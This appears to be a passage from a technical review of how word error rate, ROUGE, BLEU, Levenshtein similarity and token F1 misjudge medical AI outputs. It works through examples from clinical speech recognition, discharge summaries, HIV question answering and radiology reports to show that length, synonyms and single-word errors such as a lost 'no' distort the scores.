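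Behling therefore calculates a second rate on medical terms only, using a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. A multi-word name counts as one unit, so writing "insulin lispro" for "insulin glargine" gets no credit for "insulin".

| System | WER, all words (PriMock57) | WER, medical terms (PriMock57) | WER, all words (Eka) | WER, medical terms (Eka) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
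| Whisper base.en | 19.1% | 23.4% | 23.0% | 30.8% |
| MedASR | 42.8% | 24.5% | 17.9% | 18.6% |

Eka is a set of recordings in accented English with many drug names, and MedASR is a model trained on physicians' dictation. On the mock consultations, MedASR's ordinary WER is more than twice Whisper's, but the two models perform about equally on medical terms.

The second rate depends on which words count as medical. When Behling replaced the list with terms that a language-processing model picked out, the medical rates on Eka rose by 8 to 10 points, though the ranking of the systems stayed the same. The list also covered only 20% of the words that human annotators had marked as medical in Eka, and it includes organisms only where a diagnosis names them.

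### Word error rate and clinical harm

Losing a "not" can do as much damage as losing a drug name. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) asked two ophthalmologists to judge 298 patient utterances that a speech recogniser had got at least partly wrong, taken from follow-up calls after cataract surgery and from PriMock57. The ophthalmologists compared each utterance with the correct version and rated the effect on their understanding of the patient's condition as no change, a change with minimal clinical impact, or a change with significant impact. They agreed on 79% of the utterances (kappa 0.54) and settled the rest by discussion.

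The team then compared the ratings with automatic scores on the 278 utterances that still contained errors after filler words were removed. Kendall's tau, which measures how often two measures put pairs of items in the same order, was 0.21 for WER. Without ties, that would mean WER and the ratings put about 60% of pairs in the same order and 40% in the opposite order. Tau was similar for the character-level version (0.23) and for ROUGE-1 (0.22 with its sign reversed).

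Two of the utterances show how this happens. A doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing whether their lips were swelling or their throat was closing up. The patient began "Not throat, but", and the transcript had "not so but". The transcripts differ by only two edits in 17 words, a WER of 12%, but the second one loses the patient's denial of a dangerous symptom, and the clinicians rated the impact as significant. Another patient, asked about nausea and vomiting, said "been feeling fine actually", which became "it's sitting fine actually". The WER was 33%, and the clinicians saw no impact.

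The sample makes WER look somewhat worse than it would in routine use. It left out perfect transcripts, which do no harm and have a WER of 0, and deliberately included extra utterances with many errors, so the average WER was about 50%. The low tau shows that WER separates harmful errors from harmless ones poorly, but it is weaker evidence about whether WER can distinguish a good recogniser from a bad one.

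Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, come closer to that question. They took recordings of 272 simulated consultations, added background noise at several levels, transcribed each version with the same recogniser and had the same language model turn each transcript into a structured note. GPT-5.2 then graded the notes from 1 to 5 against a list of facts that physicians had checked, and a grade of 1 or 2 counted as unsafe. For steady noise of the kind found in offices, cafeterias and traffic, the results were:

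| Recording | WER | Unsafe notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No added noise | 16.5% | 13.6% |
| Mild noise | 17.3% | 27.2% |
| Moderate noise | 18.0% | 25.7% |
| Strong noise | 20.6% | 40.4% |

With mild noise, WER rose by only 0.71 percentage points, but the number of unsafe notes doubled from 37 to 74. Typical errors included a lost "don't" and "two hours" becoming "two days". WER ranks the four conditions in nearly the right order, so it might still help someone choose between microphones, but it does not reflect how much the conditions differ in safety. A manager who saw WERs of 16.5% and 17.3% would reasonably treat the two as equivalent. A language model rated the harm, however, and clinicians might find a smaller or larger increase.

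### How much of a draft clinicians change

Levenshtein distance can also measure how much a clinician changes a machine's draft, much as the ambient-listening pilot did with word-level edits.

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, tried this on the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that describes the patient's stay. They randomly selected 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health. Each admission had a hospital course written by physicians at the time and another written by a tool built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inside the record system.

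Ten resident physicians edited both texts to make them complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations (invented or wrong statements). They did not know who had written which text. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to edit each text.

The main outcome was the percentage edited, which is the character-level distance between the original and edited versions divided by the length of the longer one. It averaged 31.5% for the model's texts and 44.8% for the physicians', a statistically significant difference. The raw number of edits was also lower for the model's texts, at 617 characters against 782, but not significantly so (p = 0.63). The model's drafts were longer, averaging 282 words against 226, so part of the gap in percentages comes from dividing by a greater length.

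Eight attending physicians, also blinded, then compared the edited versions in pairs, with two raters for each pair. On a scale from −10 (physician's version much better) to 10 (model's version much better), the model's versions averaged 3.0 for completeness. They averaged −1.0 for freedom from confabulations, a small but significant disadvantage. Conciseness, cohesion and the combined score did not differ significantly.

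The paper concludes from the editing figures that the model's drafts were of higher quality. The ratings give this limited support, because the attending physicians saw only the edited texts. Errors that a resident overlooks also do not add to the editing figures, and the model's versions still contained slightly more confabulations after editing.

The percentage also depends on the kind of change an editor makes. Deleting a wordy but harmless paragraph can add hundreds of edits, and moving a 60-character sentence to the end of the note can add up to 120, while removing a false "no" takes only three. Even so, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) found in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* that character-level edit distance tracked clinicians' judgements at least as well as BERTScore.

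## Why correct answers can score low

The correct answer "Cryptosporidium parvum" scored only 0.40 on ROUGE-1 and 0.39 on Levenshtein similarity because it is much shorter than the reference. Length is probably the most common reason a correct answer scores low, but synonyms, abbreviations and formatting can also lower the score. Researchers often clean up the texts before scoring, which solves some of these problems.

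### Length

F1 is 2m / (c + r), for m matching words, c candidate words and r reference words. If the candidate contains every word of the reference plus some explanation, m equals r, and the score is:

F1 = 2r / (r + c)

The ROUGE-1 F1 score is 2m / (r + c), where m is the number of matching words, r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the candidate answer. Each word of explanation that appears in only one of the two texts increases the denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged. If the candidate is the shorter text and takes all its words from the reference, m equals c and the score is 2c / (r + c). A correct two-word answer therefore scores 4/10 against an eight-word reference.

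Differences in length also limit Levenshtein similarity. Each insertion or deletion changes a text's length by one, and a substitution leaves it unchanged, so the distance is at least the difference between the two lengths. The similarity therefore cannot exceed the shorter length divided by the longer one.

Each cell below gives the highest possible F1, then the highest possible Levenshtein similarity, with all lengths in words:

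| Words in the answer | 2-word reference | 5-word reference | 20-word reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.57 / 0.40 | 0.18 / 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.57 / 0.40 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.40 / 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.18 / 0.10 | 0.40 / 0.25 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.18 / 0.10 | 0.57 / 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.33 / 0.20 |

When an output contains the whole reference answer, its score depends only on the ratio of their lengths, so a sentence or two of explanation lowers the score most when the reference is a bare name. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which the correct label is "positive" and the model's output has four words, including that one. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.4, although the model chose the right label.

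Scores that favour recall penalise long answers less. A 20-word answer that contains a two-word reference has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1, so its F1 is 0.18, but its METEOR Fmean is 0.53.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length was the most frequent cause of ROUGE's errors on general-knowledge questions. The study tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score reached 0.3. When asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model gave the author and the right year in a 12-word sentence, but the reference was just "1813", so the F1 is 2/13, or 0.15. Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens (words or parts of words) consistently scored below 0.3, whether right or wrong. By the formula above, a 100-word answer can reach 0.3 only if the reference has at least 18 words, and reference answers to trivia questions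 are seldom that long.

In the same study, the answers that a language-model judge marked as wrong tended to be longer than the ones it marked as right. A metric that penalises length will therefore agree with the judge some of the time without detecting any error.

### One-word references

A one-word reference has no bigrams (pairs of adjacent words), so no answer can match it on ROUGE-2. This happened in *Developing foundations for biomedical knowledgebases from literature using large language models* (2025), in which Miao, Zhang and colleagues asked five language models, each in two set-ups, to extract 11 kinds of information from papers about biomarkers that predict whether a cancer immunotherapy will work. One task was to name the species tested, and the reference was "Human" for all nine test papers.

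Two human inspectors scored the answers, and the models did better on this task than on any other, with most getting full marks. The software returned a ROUGE-2 of 0 for all 90 answers, although the recall is 0/0 and therefore undefined. A ROUGE-2 average over all 11 tasks would count these zeros as failures on the task where the models did best.

ROUGE-1 works on one-word references but allows little variation. If the reference is "human", the answer "human" scores 1, "human patients" scores 0.67, and "humans" scores 0 unless the program removes word endings. Miao's team computed BLEU only on single words because most answers were short.

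Correct answers can also score low because they are very short. *Overview of the ClinIQLink 2025 Shared Task on Medical Question-Answering* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes a US National Library of Medicine contest with 4,978 medical question-and-answer pairs. One of the models, Google's FLAN-UL2, often replied to short questions with a noun phrase of one or two words. These replies scored zero on BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, even when their meaning was acceptable.

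### Synonyms and abbreviations

Most overlap scores give no credit for a synonym, and Levenshtein similarity gives credit only for letters the two names share. Doctors often write "MI" for myocardial infarction (a heart attack). In lower case, "mi" has two characters and "myocardial infarction" has 21. Both letters of "mi" appear in order in the full term, so the distance is 19 and the similarity is 2/21, or 0.10. If the comparison is case-sensitive, "MI" shares no characters with the lower-case term and scores 0.

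A correct answer can score low when it uses a different name for the same drug. "Adrenaline" and "epinephrine" are the same drug, but their normalized Levenshtein similarity is 0.36. "Norepinephrine" is a different drug, and its similarity to "epinephrine" is 0.79.

Paraphrase can also lower the scores of correct longer answers. The usual four-word version of BLEU gives no credit for reordered phrases, and *WILSON* notes that it approaches zero on long pathology descriptions with a single reference unless the wording follows that reference closely. In the ClinIQLink contest, larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B often had a BLEU below 0.1 on answers that scored above 0.60 on a measure of similarity in meaning. Colelough and colleagues take these answers to be correct paraphrases. The evidence is indirect, because an answer can be similar in meaning to the reference and still be wrong, and the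 team found its automatic metrics ineffective on open-ended questions. The gap between BLEU and the similarity score was wider for larger models, while some smaller ones stayed closer to the references' wording. If the larger models' paraphrases were mostly correct, BLEU would understate how much better those models are.

### Format

A model can give exactly the right content in a form that the reference does not use. Here are some common cases:

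- **Lists:** If the reference is "fever, chills, cough" and the answer is "cough, fever, chills", ROUGE-1 is 1, but ROUGE-L is 0.67 and ROUGE-2 is 0.50. The order of symptoms in such a list usually has no medical meaning.
- **Units:** "0.5 g" and "500 mg" are the same dose, but they share no words and have a Levenshtein similarity of 0.33. A blood glucose of 7.0 mmol/L is the same as 126 mg/dL, and none of these metrics converts units.
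- **Option letters:** When researchers turn a multiple-choice exam into a test of free text, a model may still answer "B". If the reference is the name of the organism, the two texts have nothing in common. FLAN-UL2 answered ClinIQLink's list questions with bare letters, which worked there only because the scoring program expected options.
- **Refusals:** A refusal shares few words with an ordinary reference and scores close to 0.

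A low score for a refusal is usually fair, since the model has not answered the question. But if a question leaves out the patient's kidney function and the dose depends on it, a careful doctor would decline to name a dose. A model that does the same gets a high overlap score only if the reference also declines. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes a rule for such cases in QuAC, a set of conversational questions about passages of text. If at least half of a question's references say that it cannot be answered, the model must also abstain to get credit. Otherwise, the scoring program discards those references. On a medical test set without such references, every appropriate refusal would score low.

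### HIVMedQA

The *Cryptosporidium* question comes from HIVMedQA, whose final version is *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (2026), by Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues. HIVMedQA has 63 questions in four groups: 11 on basic facts about HIV, ten adapted from the first step of the US licensing exam, 21 longer patient cases from the later steps, and versions of those cases altered to mislead the model. Ten models from 2024 and 2025 answered each question five times, under instructions to be brief and clear.

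The study's lexical score, MedSynF1, is a version of token F1 that compares medical terms instead of all words. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues give the procedure in the supplement to the earlier preprint:

1. A language-processing program extracts the medical terms from the answer and the reference.
2. The program expands each term into a set of synonyms.
3. A reference term counts as matched if its set shares an entry with the set of an answer term that has not yet been matched.
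4. Precision, recall and F1 follow from the number of matches in the usual way.

To see how high a correct answer could score, the team had GPT-4o rephrase the references without changing their meaning. The rephrased answers averaged 0.47 on the version of the metric without synonyms. Adding synonyms from SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary, raised the average to 0.49, and adding them from WordNet or a list written by GPT-4o raised it to 0.50. Also reducing words to their dictionary form ("diagnosed" to "diagnosis") raised the average with GPT-4o's list to 0.53, and the team used this version for everything else.

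The team chose the version that gave the rephrased references the highest score. This tests whether a metric scores correct answers high but not whether it scores wrong ones low, so the team would have chosen a metric that gave every answer a 1. GPT-4o wrote the rephrased answers and the chosen list, so the list may fit GPT-4o's wording better than a clinician's. The 0.53 that the paper calls the upper bound for AI answers is the average score of one model's paraphrases, and an answer that copied the reference would score 1.

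The models scored far below that:

| Model | MedSynF1 |
| --- | --- |
| Meditron 3 70B | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 |
| NVLM-D 72B | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.15 |
| Med42 v2 70B | 0.14 |
| Rephrased references | 0.53 |

One study included Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, as an example of poor performance. Asked how often patients must take HIV drugs, it suggested taking them less often as the amount of virus in the blood rises, which is dangerous advice. In 12% of its responses, it said it could not help, give medical advice or offer a diagnosis. Its text-similarity score was still only 0.02 below that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which a language-model judge ranked second of the ten models.

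Correct answers can score low partly because they are long. The models were told to be brief, but their answers varied a lot in length. On the *Cryptosporidium* question, a rephrased reference, "The organism most likely responsible is Cryptosporidium parvum", scored 1.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro also named *Cryptosporidium* as the most likely organism, but it first went through the patient's symptoms, travel history and stool test, and it scored 0.15. One matching term gives this score if the two lists of terms have 13 entries in total (2/13).

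Ordinary token F1 would give Gemini's answer 0.33, because it also counts the shared words "most likely causal organism is". Comparing only medical terms increased the penalty for length here, because the explanation is full of them. Part of the deduction may be fair, since the answer leaves out the species and a strict marker might deduct something for that. On another question, Gemini correctly diagnosed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare brain infection, but scored 0.20 because of the explanation around the diagnosis.

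Four clinicians also rated nine of the answers, all to patient cases. MedSynF1 had a Spearman correlation of 0.235 (p = 0.54) with their average rating for medical knowledge. With only nine answers, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.5 to 0.8, so the result is consistent with either a useless metric or a fairly good one. The rephrased references and the weakest model's scores are much better evidence against MedSynF1 than this correlation.

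### What preprocessing can repair

Some of these problems have simple fixes. The next table applies them to three answers to the *Cryptosporidium* question: the short answer, the same name abbreviated to "C. parvum", and Gemini's long answer. All scores are token F1, computed after the usual SQuAD text cleaning.

| Remedy | "Cryptosporidium parvum" | "C. parvum" | Gemini's long answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
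| Text cleaning only | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Synonym list that includes "C. parvum" | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Cryptosporidium parvum" as a second reference | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Organism's name extracted from the answer only | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Organism's name extracted from the answer and the reference | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Name extracted from both, plus the synonym list | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

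Text cleaning does not fix mismatches caused by extra words. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) used the SQuAD text-cleaning rules and also accepted alternative names for each answer to a trivia question. Exact match still gave lower accuracy than a language-model judge because it rejected correct answers that contained extra words.

Synonym lists help with names, but the gain in HIVMedQA was only about 0.03, or 0.06 when words were also reduced to their dictionary forms. A list cannot cover every phrase that describes a condition. Abbreviations are also ambiguous. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate, and a list that accepts all three will accept some wrong answers. The quality of GPT-4o's list also dropped significantly when Cardenal-Antolin's team asked for synonyms of more than ten terms at a time.

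Comparing an answer with several references works well when the answer can be phrased in only a few ways. *Evaluation of Question Generation Needs More References* (2023) added machine-written paraphrases of the reference when scoring computer-generated questions. This raised the correlation with human scores, and the gains levelled off at about five references. BLEU rose by 0.23 for questions that people had accepted and by only 0.04 for those they had rejected.

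The evidence for using several references is weaker for long texts. *SQuALITY* (2022), on summaries of long documents, found that the number of references made little difference to the correlation between metric scores and human judgments. A summary's best score over the references was close to its average score, so no reference was much nearer to it than the others. The same may be true of medical advice. In *MORQA*, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) scored one clinician's answers to questions about wounds against the answers of two others, and got a ROUGE-L of 0.44 and a BLEU of 0.05. Extra references also do not remove the limit that length places on scores, because a long answer can score well only if at least one reference is also long.

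Extracting the final answer is the most effective remedy in the table, but only if the program also extracts the name from the reference. Comparing just "Cryptosporidium" from Gemini's answer with the full reference sentence lowers the score from 0.33 to 0.25, while keeping the whole last clause of the answer raises it to 0.92. Two studies that both report "extracting the final answer" could therefore get very different scores for the same model.

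The usual way to extract a model's answer is to ask it to write "Answer:" and score whatever follows. *xFinder* (2024) uses a language model to find the answer instead. If an output contains several answers, the extractor must decide whether a later one corrects an earlier one. If the output doesn't settle on an answer, or gives one that isn't on the list of allowed answers, the extractor returns "No valid answer". This suits an exam question, but a doctor with an uncertain case often names two possible diagnoses and a test to tell them apart, and that may be the best answer available. A treatment plan or a clinic note has no single final answer to extract.

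Extraction by fixed rules also fails when a model ignores the required format. In the ClinIQLink contest, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote long chains of reasoning and often left out a clear final answer. The scoring program could not read any of its answers to the 813 true/false questions and failed to read 624 of its answers to the 714 list questions. Its accuracy was 0 on both the true/false and multiple-choice questions, and it came last of 25 entries. Colelough and colleagues attribute this to poor compliance with the format, not poor understanding. Newer models may follow formats more reliably. In the biomarker study, about 5% of the GPT models' responses put text before the required data format, and Miao and colleagues had to extract the answers by hand, but DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash always followed the format.

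**Forcing a short format** through the prompt makes extraction unnecessary if the model complies. In *The Illusion of Progress*, both models often ignored an instruction to answer as briefly as possible. Adding five example questions with short answers worked better, but it had side effects. These are two of the results, where NQ-Open is a set of 3,610 real Google queries:

| Questions and model | Prompt | Correct by ROUGE-L | Correct by language-model judge | Refusals |
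| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | Instruction only | 29.0% | 64.8% | 2 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | With examples | 53.8% | 69.7% | 11 |
| NQ-Open, Llama | Instruction only | 24.2% | 43.2% | 139 |
| NQ-Open, Llama | With examples | 28.1% | 29.2% | 692 |

With the examples, Mistral's accuracy rose by almost 25 percentage points when measured by ROUGE-L, but by only 5 according to the judge. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from shorter answers, and many answers that the judge accepted still counted as wrong under ROUGE-L. Llama's accuracy rose by 4 points under ROUGE-L and fell by 14 according to the judge. This left the two measures almost equal, but mainly because Llama refused five times as many questions.

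## Why wrong answers can score high and pass a cut-off

The wrong sentence "Giardia lamblia is the most likely causal organism" scores 0.75 on ROUGE-1, although none of the words it shares with the reference names an organism. Overlap scores and Levenshtein similarity give every word or character about the same weight, whatever its medical importance, so an answer that gets only the decisive word wrong can still score high. This matters most in studies that count every answer above a cut-off as correct.

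### One wrong word among many

If a candidate copies an n-word reference except for one replaced word, its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 1 − 1/n. In a 100-word X-ray report, one replaced word lowers both to 0.99, ROUGE-2 to 0.98 and BLEU to about 0.97. The loss is the same whether "left" replaces "right" or "seen" replaces "noted". A report with 20 harmless synonyms therefore loses 20 times as much ROUGE-1 as a report whose only error is naming the wrong lung.

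The effect is easier to see in short texts. Each reference below has a wrong answer and a correct one:

| Reference | Answer | Verdict | ROUGE-1 F1 | Levenshtein similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no evidence of pneumonia | evidence of pneumonia | wrong | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| no evidence of pneumonia | no pneumonia | correct | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| hypertension | hypotension | wrong | 0.00 | 0.83 |
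| hypertension | high blood pressure | correct | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| left pleural effusion | right pleural effusion | wrong | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| left pleural effusion | left-sided effusion | correct | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| irregularly marginated 3-cm mass in the lingula | the same with "8-cm" | wrong | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| irregularly marginated 3-cm mass in the lingula | the same with "lesion" for "mass" | correct | 0.88 | 0.90 |

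The lingula is part of the left lung. The size error comes from *ReEvalMed*, which also lists "lesion" for "mass" as a harmless change.

"Evidence of pneumonia" has an F1 of 6/7 against the reference "No evidence of pneumonia", because all three of its words occur in the four-word reference. But leaving out "no" reverses the diagnosis. Removing function words before scoring can make this worse, although it greatly improved ROUGE's agreement with human judges in some of Lin's summarisation data. Some widely used lists of function words include "no" and "not", and with such a list the two phrases become identical and score 1.

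Giving rare words more weight does not solve the problem either. CIDEr, an image-captioning metric, does this to emphasise informative phrases, but "no", "left" and "right" are very common in X-ray reports and would get little weight.

"Hypertension" and "hypotension" differ by two edits, one substitution and one deletion, and the longer word has 12 letters, so their Levenshtein similarity is 1 − 2/12, or about 0.83. ROUGE-1 compares whole words, so it counts the two as a mismatch, but a wrong answer can still score high when the words around the error match. "The patient has hypotension" scores 0.75 against "The patient has hypertension" because three of the four words are the same.

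Numbers are the worst case for character-level comparison because changing or adding one digit is a single edit. Writing "50 mg" for "5 mg", a tenfold dose error, scores 0.80 in a five-character text, and the wrong tumour size above scores 0.98 in a 47-character text.

### Missing and invented findings

The same arithmetic applies to omissions. Suppose a 100-word reference contains the sentences "There is a small left pneumothorax" (air around the lung, which can be an emergency) and "The heart size is within normal limits". A candidate that omits the pneumothorax sentence and copies everything else has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.969. A candidate that omits only the heart sentence scores 0.964, because that sentence is one word longer. Adding an invented pneumothorax sentence to an otherwise perfect report lowers the score by about as much, to 0.971.

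*Image-aware Evaluation of Generated Medical Reports* (2024) tested this on 440 hand-edited chest X-ray reports. Some edits affected the description of disease, and others affected only general sentences. Word-overlap scores changed by about the same amount for both kinds of edit. Scores from metrics that compare the clinical terms in two reports changed much more when the description of disease was missing.

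### Tests with inserted errors

Several other studies have inserted errors into medical text and measured the change in score. *ReEvalMed* has the most detailed breakdown for overlap scores. It used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to rewrite chest X-ray reports, changing one aspect at a time. Half of the 400 rewrites contain a dangerous error, such as "Pneumothorax is present" in place of "No evidence of pneumothorax". The other half contain a harmless change, such as "There is no definite pleural effusion" in place of "No pleural effusion is seen". Clinicians checked all the pairs of original and rewritten text.

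A useful metric would score the harmless rewrites higher. These are the averages on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Aspect changed | ROUGE-L, dangerous | ROUGE-L, harmless | BLEU, dangerous | BLEU, harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Location | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Severity | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Size or distance | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
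| All 400 pairs | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.42 |

The rows for location and severity cover only misstated facts, not omitted or invented ones. Each figure in the first four rows is based on ten pairs, so the differences between the rows mean little.

The gap in scores between dangerous and harmless rewrites is partly due to the study's design. The team kept plenty of unchanged text around the dangerous errors, so that the error would be the main difference, but cut much of the surrounding text from the harmless pairs. With equal context, the gap would probably be smaller. The high scores of the dangerous rewrites are harder to attribute to the design, because a serious error in a real report would also have correct text around it.

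The team also rewrote four reports at five levels of severity each. All the metrics tested gave a higher average score to reports with a single dangerous error than to reports with minor, harmless mistakes. They also scored reports that contradicted themselves above reports with several dangerous errors. *ReEvalMed* attributes both reversals to the amount of text changed, because the worse reports happened to involve smaller edits. Four reports per level are too few to measure the effect reliably, but the result is consistent with how text-similarity scores are calculated.

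*RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison using 599 radiology reports. Each report was rewritten once with synonyms, which kept its meaning, and once with antonyms, which reversed it. ROUGE-1 scored the synonym version higher in 45% of cases, ROUGE-L in 47% and BLEU on single words in 56%, about as often as chance. The team's own metric, which uses a language model to compare the reports finding by finding, did so in 597 cases. The team also designed the test, but the result shows that a metric can tell the two versions apart.

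In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) edited reports of spine MRI scans. Paraphrasing lowered BLEU by 14.2% and BERTScore by 6.6%. Reversing a negation lowered the score by 6.6%, naming the wrong level of the spine by 5.3%, and swapping one diagnosis for another by 5.5%. They do not name the metric for these last three figures, but their chart of the experiment plots BERTScore, so the figures are probably not for BLEU.

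The paper's distinction between harmless and dangerous edits is also questionable. It counts replacing "disc bulge" with "disc protrusion" as a paraphrase and replacing "disc herniation" with "disc bulge" as an error, but radiologists classify a protrusion as a type of herniation. It also counts replacing "stenosis" with "narrowing" as an error, although stenosis means narrowing.

*CTest-Metric* (2026) inserted increasingly serious errors into CT reports. BERTScore fell by only about 0.02 even when a report had several errors. Embedding scores such as BERTScore therefore seem to share some of this weakness.

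These results do not cover Levenshtein similarity, but it can be calculated from its formula. In a 100-word report of roughly 600 characters, deleting "no" and the space after it takes three edits, which gives a similarity of about 0.995.

### Errors that spread from the record

Those tests put errors directly into the text being scored. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* instead put errors in the patient's record and checked whether a model's summary repeated them.

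For each admission, a language model rephrased a passage in the notes and then added a diagnosis that appeared nowhere else in the record, worded as a possibility. Another model, Gemma 4 26B, wrote two summaries of the hospital course, one from the record with the added diagnosis and one from the record with only the rephrased passage. The added diagnosis appeared in the first summary but not the second in 24.6% of cases where it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% where it was one that rarely does.

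The average ROUGE-L changed by less than 0.001 in both groups. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the summary and the clinician's text have 300 words each, with a ROUGE-L of 0.25. Adding ten words about a false diagnosis to the summary lowers the score to 0.246. If a quarter of the summaries have such an addition, the average falls by 0.001. The study's 95% intervals extend about 0.002 in each direction, so a change of this size would be too small to detect.

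A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that the record did not support 14 of the added diagnoses. Seven of these reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

Methods other than word matching can fail in the same way. A language-model judge that graded the whole summaries for accuracy, coverage and usability gave no detectably lower grades. Only an evaluator that checked for the specific diagnosis detected the problem.

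### Imitating the reference's style

A model can also score higher by imitating the wording of the references. If every reference in a test follows the pattern "[name] is the most likely causal organism", a model that copies the pattern but always names the wrong organism scores 0.75 on ROUGE-1, while a model that gives only the right name scores 0.40.

Fine-tuning encourages this kind of imitation because it trains a model to predict the next word of each training text, whether that word belongs to a stock phrase or a medical fact. When the test references come from the same source as the training texts, the model's overlap scores should rise even if it has learned no medicine.

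The Llama 2 study by Sun and colleagues appears to be a case of this. They trained the model once through the 5,000 synthetic conversations, which ChatGPT had written with the help of a database of diseases. They then scored 84 conversations on the overlap metrics and had GPT-4 rate the answers to 20 randomly chosen questions from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them:

| Measure | Original model | Fine-tuned model | p-value |
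| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU (84 conversations) | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.182 | 0.221 | 0.007 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.016 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.170 | 0.206 | 0.010 |
| METEOR | 0.100 | 0.123 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4: accuracy (20 questions) | 2.80 | 2.65 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4: comprehensiveness | 3.55 | 3.30 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4: helpfulness | 3.25 | 3.15 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4: relevance | 2.75 | 2.60 | 0.69 |

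The paper reports a 549% improvement in BLEU, but the score started near 0 and was still close to 0 after fine-tuning. All five overlap gains are statistically significant, so the fine-tuned model's replies did become more like the references. ChatGPT wrote those references, so the gains may reflect ChatGPT's phrasing more than a doctor's.

The GPT-4 ratings are weak evidence in the other direction. If the p-values come from ordinary t-tests, a difference would have had to be at least about 0.6 to 0.75 points to be significant with 20 questions, so the fine-tuned model could be somewhat better or worse than the original without the study detecting it. Still, ROUGE-L rose by about a fifth with no sign of better medical answers, and a paper that gave only the overlap scores would have reported an improvement.

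### Turning a score into a verdict

Many studies need a yes-or-no label for each answer. A common example is research on detecting hallucinations (false or invented statements), where a detector gives each answer a number that should be higher if the answer is wrong. To test the detector, researchers need to know which of several thousand answers are wrong. Hiring people to mark them is expensive, so many studies label an answer correct if its ROUGE-L exceeds a cut-off, often 0.3 or 0.5.

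Length alone determines many of these labels. By the length formula in the previous section, a correct answer that contains the whole reference scores below 0.5 if it is more than three times as long as the reference, and below 0.3 if it is more than about 5.7 times as long. A wrong answer of the same length as the reference can still reach 0.5 with half of its words wrong.

Here is how four answers fare at three cut-offs:

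| Answer | Verdict | ROUGE-L | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Cryptosporidium parvum" | correct | 0.40 | pass | fail | fail |
| "Giardia lamblia is the most likely causal organism" | wrong | 0.75 | pass | pass | pass |
| "no pneumonia" | correct | 0.67 | pass | pass | fail |
| "evidence of pneumonia" | wrong | 0.86 | pass | pass | pass |

No cut-off gets all four right, because both wrong answers score higher than both correct ones. Raising the cut-off rejects the correct answers first.

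The effect on a model's reported accuracy depends on two rates. Let p be the share of answers that are really correct, a the share of correct answers that pass the cut-off, and b the share of wrong answers that pass. Then:

reported accuracy = a × p + b × (1 − p)

Let a be the share of a model's correct answers that pass the cut-off, and b the share of its wrong answers that pass. If a and b were the same for every model, the reported accuracies would be wrong, but the models would still be ranked correctly as long as a is larger than b. In practice, a and b depend on how each model writes. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time but words its answers freely, so that 40% of its correct answers and 5% of its wrong ones pass. Its reported accuracy is 29.5%. Another model is right only 50% of the time but imitates the wording of the reference answers, so that 90% of its correct answers and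 50% of its wrong ones pass. Its reported accuracy is 70%.

### A cut-off of 0.5 on medical questions

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) used such labels in *Word-Sequence Entropy* to test a measure of uncertainty for medical answers. They ran seven open models with 7 billion parameters on five sets of medical questions from sources such as COVID-19 articles, research abstracts and medical exams. The models are now several generations old, but this section is about the labelling method.

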